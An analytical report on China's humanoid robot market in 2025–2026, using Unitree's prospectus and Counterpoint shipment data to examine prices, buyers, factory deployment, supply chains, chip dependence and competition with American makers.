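Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, up from 107 million the year before. Humanoids overtook robot dogs as its largest source of revenue, at 52 per cent, although it sold more than four times as many dogs.

| Unitree's humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 3.0 | 107.3 | 867.8 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
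| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |

The 2023 column covers only five early H1s, so the fall since 2024 is more informative. The average price dropped by 36 per cent in a year, partly because customers bought more of the smaller G1 and partly because Unitree cut prices to keep its market share. Dividing production costs by units sold gives an average of about 61,000 yuan per humanoid in 2025, down from 80,000. The average price therefore fell faster than the average cost, but Unitree's margin was still high enough to allow more price cuts.

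Prices have probably fallen a good deal further since 2025. Counterpoint estimates that Unitree shipped 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 average price, they would have brought in 1.16 billion yuan, more than the 1.05 to 1.13 billion yuan that Unitree expected from all its products. If humanoids provided 60 per cent of Unitree's expected revenue, their average price would have been between 90,000 and 115,000 yuan, depending on the shipment count used. Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan.

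Universities, laboratories and technology companies buy most of these robots. An article printed in the China Securities Journal alongside 张 (2026), *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, attributed more than 70 per cent of Unitree's revenue to research and education, but did not state the period.

Unitree's customer list is consistent with this. The company's five largest customers provided only 12 per cent of its revenue in 2025. The biggest, an unnamed European company, spent 53 million yuan, enough for at most about 320 humanoids at the average price. A manufacturer staffing its production lines with robots would order far more. However, dealers handle 38 per cent of Unitree's sales, so some final users do not appear on the list.

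Unitree's sales grew more than fivefold in China in 2025 and 3.4-fold abroad. The company attributes the difference to government support, the general growth of the industry, and the national recognition it gained from its gala act, Yang BOT.

### What this says about robot labour

Laboratories buy humanoids to write software for them or to test ideas. A robot can be worth its price to a laboratory even if it never does useful work, and the number of robots a laboratory needs depends on its research budget and staff. Companies that hire robots for shopping centres and parties pay for the attention the robots attract, which may fade as the machines become familiar. Unitree's average price in 2025 was already close to Guotai Securities' threshold of 160,000 yuan, but that threshold applies only to robots that do a worker's job, and neither kind of buyer is replacing a worker.

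Demand for humanoids in research could still lead to demand for them as workers. Many humanoids go to centres that record training data for robots' AI models. Leju Robotics, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026, has supplied several of these centres. If the training works, factories will have a reason to buy humanoids. Otherwise, the centres will stop ordering once they have enough robots, and local governments, which support some of the centres, will have paid for much of the early market.

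Unitree told investors that ordinary consumers do not yet need a general-purpose robot, and that in many industrial settings people, conventional industrial robots and automated equipment offer better value. It also warned that falling demand for rented robots could lead to price competition among makers.

### Factories, shops and homes in 2026

Counterpoint's breakdown by use is the best indication of how many humanoids were put to work in the first half of the year. The robot counts below are its percentages multiplied by a total of 22,000.

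| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. Their share is rising modestly. In April, IDC estimated that performance, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 per cent of deployments. The closest categories in Counterpoint's figures, the first two rows of the table, add up to about 82 per cent.

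Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict this, since it assigns more than 70 per cent of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications", up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. The difference is probably due to the word "commercial", which could cover a robot that greets customers in a shop or one that a rental company hires out to dance. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's X2 is popular with such rental companies.

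AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines with its partners Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, and Joyson Electronics, a car-parts maker. Galbot's robots work in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, and in March Galbot said it had successfully tested its robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL. Galbot shipped more than 1,100 humanoids in the half-year, about 5 per cent of the world total.

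UBTech depends more on factories than the others do, with customers mainly in the car and electronics industries. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan including related services, or 760,000 yuan each, more than four times Unitree's average. UBTech still lost 715 million yuan that year before one-off items, while Unitree made 591 million. Some of UBTech's loss came from other products, which include lawnmowers and classroom robots, but the contrast suggests that it is currently easier to make money selling humanoids for experimentation than for factory work.

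Counterpoint gives no speeds, error rates or hours of operation for any of these sites. The clearest comparison with human workers is still the UBTech founder's admission that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient. At that rate, the 4,000 robots that went to factories and warehouses would do the work of about 2,000 people on the same shift. They would do more if they ran through the night and less if they sat idle between tests, but shipment figures don't show how much the robots are used.

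Very few humanoids go to homes, although Galbot's gala film showed housework. Counterpoint lists no share for housework, and UBTech's home brand, UWORLD, offers companionship, education and entertainment.

Unitree itself still relies on people to build its robots. It hires outside workers, mainly for assembly, and its spending on them rose from 19 million yuan in 2024 to 68 million in 2025, almost in proportion to the number of machines it made. It was testing its AI models in its factory but had not yet installed its general-purpose model in its robots on a large scale.

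### Why Chinese companies can build them cheaply

Each joint of an electric humanoid contains a motor, a reducer (a set of gears that converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one), a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and electronics to drive the motor. A humanoid has dozens of joints, so small savings on each joint add up to a large saving on the whole robot.

Unitree designs its own motors, reducers and LiDAR and uses many of the same parts in its dogs and its humanoids. The dogs gave it experience and production volume before it had a humanoid to sell. A robot dog typically has 12 powered joints, so the 23,000 dogs that Unitree sold in 2025 needed more than 270,000 joint motors. A start-up that makes only humanoids would have to sell thousands of them to need that many motors.

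Nearby suppliers provide much of the rest. Unitree spent 794 million yuan on materials in 2025, half of it on mechanical parts such as machined and cast metal. Its five largest suppliers received less than a quarter of the total. It also outsources routine work such as moulding plastic and winding motor coils. With so many suppliers, it can replace one that is late or expensive and change a design quickly.

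Making humanoids takes skills similar to those in China's electric-car and consumer-electronics industries. Carmakers know about motors, batteries and mass production, and phone makers know about precision parts and cooling. This overlap helps robot companies find suppliers, but also makes it easier for carmakers to enter the market. The carmaker Xpeng, for example, plans to mass-produce its IRON humanoid by the end of 2026.

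State media gives a similar explanation. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) credited supply chains and the size of the home market. Fortune also mentions massive state support, which is not among the expert's reasons.

Export figures are a poor measure of this strength because they include all kinds of robots. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) cites customs data showing robot exports worth 11.32 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. Unitree's overseas sales for all of 2025, including robot dogs, were 732 million yuan.

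### The chips that China still imports

Unitree buys imported goods through agents in China. These goods make up about 20 per cent of its spending on materials, or roughly 160 million yuan in 2025. Unitree warns in its prospectus that tighter American export controls could disrupt these purchases. The prospectus does not state how much of the money is spent on computing chips, but MERICS found that most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's chips or software.

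The Committee of 100 is more confident. Its report, as Tao and Zhang summarise it, says China can make everything from key chips and components to complete robots. Both accounts could be right, because a humanoid needs many kinds of chip, and the simple ones that control a motor are much easier to replace than the powerful processors that run AI models. Chinese alternatives to those processors exist, and UBTech is working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips, but it is unclear how well they perform in a working robot.

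The dependence therefore matters least for the robots that sell best today. A dancing or laboratory robot needs only modest computing power, and customers often write their own software. A robot that has to recognise unfamiliar parts and decide how to pick them up needs much more, both on board and for training. Unitree's spending on rented computing and other cloud services rose from 1.2 million yuan in 2024 to 15.2 million in 2025, when it stepped up its work on AI models. Further US restrictions on these chips would probably do more damage to the factory robots of the next few years than to the current business.

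### How American makers compare

American companies ship far fewer humanoids than Chinese ones. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia. Unitree's prospectus puts Figure and Agility Robotics at around 150 each, though neither company has confirmed the number. In the first half of 2026, makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600, if Smart Analytics Global's figure of 97 per cent for China's share of shipments is right.

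Shipment totals are not an entirely fair way to compare American companies with Chinese ones, however. Tesla has not yet put its Optimus robot on sale and uses it mainly for internal development and testing, so the robots in its own factories do not count as sales. Figure has concentrated on industrial customers and tested its second model in a car factory in 2024. Chinese companies reached their totals largely by selling to laboratories and entertainers.

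Even so, China probably leads in factory humanoids too. Counterpoint's percentages imply that roughly 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses. If every humanoid from outside China were among them, those would account for only about 600. This comparison mixes two firms' data, but the gap is wide enough that a fairly large error would not close it.

Judging whether the Chinese robots work better would require testing them and their rivals on the same task for the same number of hours and counting their mistakes. Unitree's prospectus lists Tesla first among its potential competitors, citing Tesla's AI, its experience of mass production and its factories, where it could use the robots. Tesla has begun trial production of a third-generation Optimus in small batches.

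### From the stage to the factory

Chinese industry bodies say the sector has already moved from demonstrations to work. The Committee of 100's report, published in August at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, says the sector has moved past small-batch trials into routine deployment at scale, and cites the 40,000 shipments as evidence. But that total counts a robot shipped to a dance troupe the same as one shipped to a car plant, so it cannot show where the robots went.

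A more cautious account from the same conference, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), reported that leading manufacturers were putting robots to work on "trial factory lines". Visitors to the conference could watch humanoids sort smartphones on a conveyor belt and inspect power equipment. These tasks are more useful than kung fu, but the exhibitors still chose the objects and the setting.

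The sceptics' best evidence comes from the industry. Unitree told investors that humanoids still lack the dexterity and judgement for unstandardised work, and that nobody has yet tested their battery life and durability on a large scale. In the China Securities Journal, 张 notes that leading Chinese and foreign makers expect research, teaching, performance and services to remain the main uses in the short and medium term, with factories and homes coming later. The planning agency's warning about overheating is consistent with this evidence, since companies are increasing output although buyers have yet to show that they need the robots' labour.

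The 2026 figures support a modest version of the official claim. Several companies have robots on real production lines, and factories and warehouses now take nearly a fifth of shipments. Even Counterpoint, an optimistic forecaster, expects service and industrial uses to become the main source of growth only over the next five years.

UBTech's sales will be an early test of industrial demand. The company has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S, its industrial humanoid, to 5,000, up from 2,000–3,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it would have to deliver at least four times as many in the second half to meet the target. Repeat orders from the same factories would be better evidence of demand, because after using a robot for six months a company knows whether another is worth buying.
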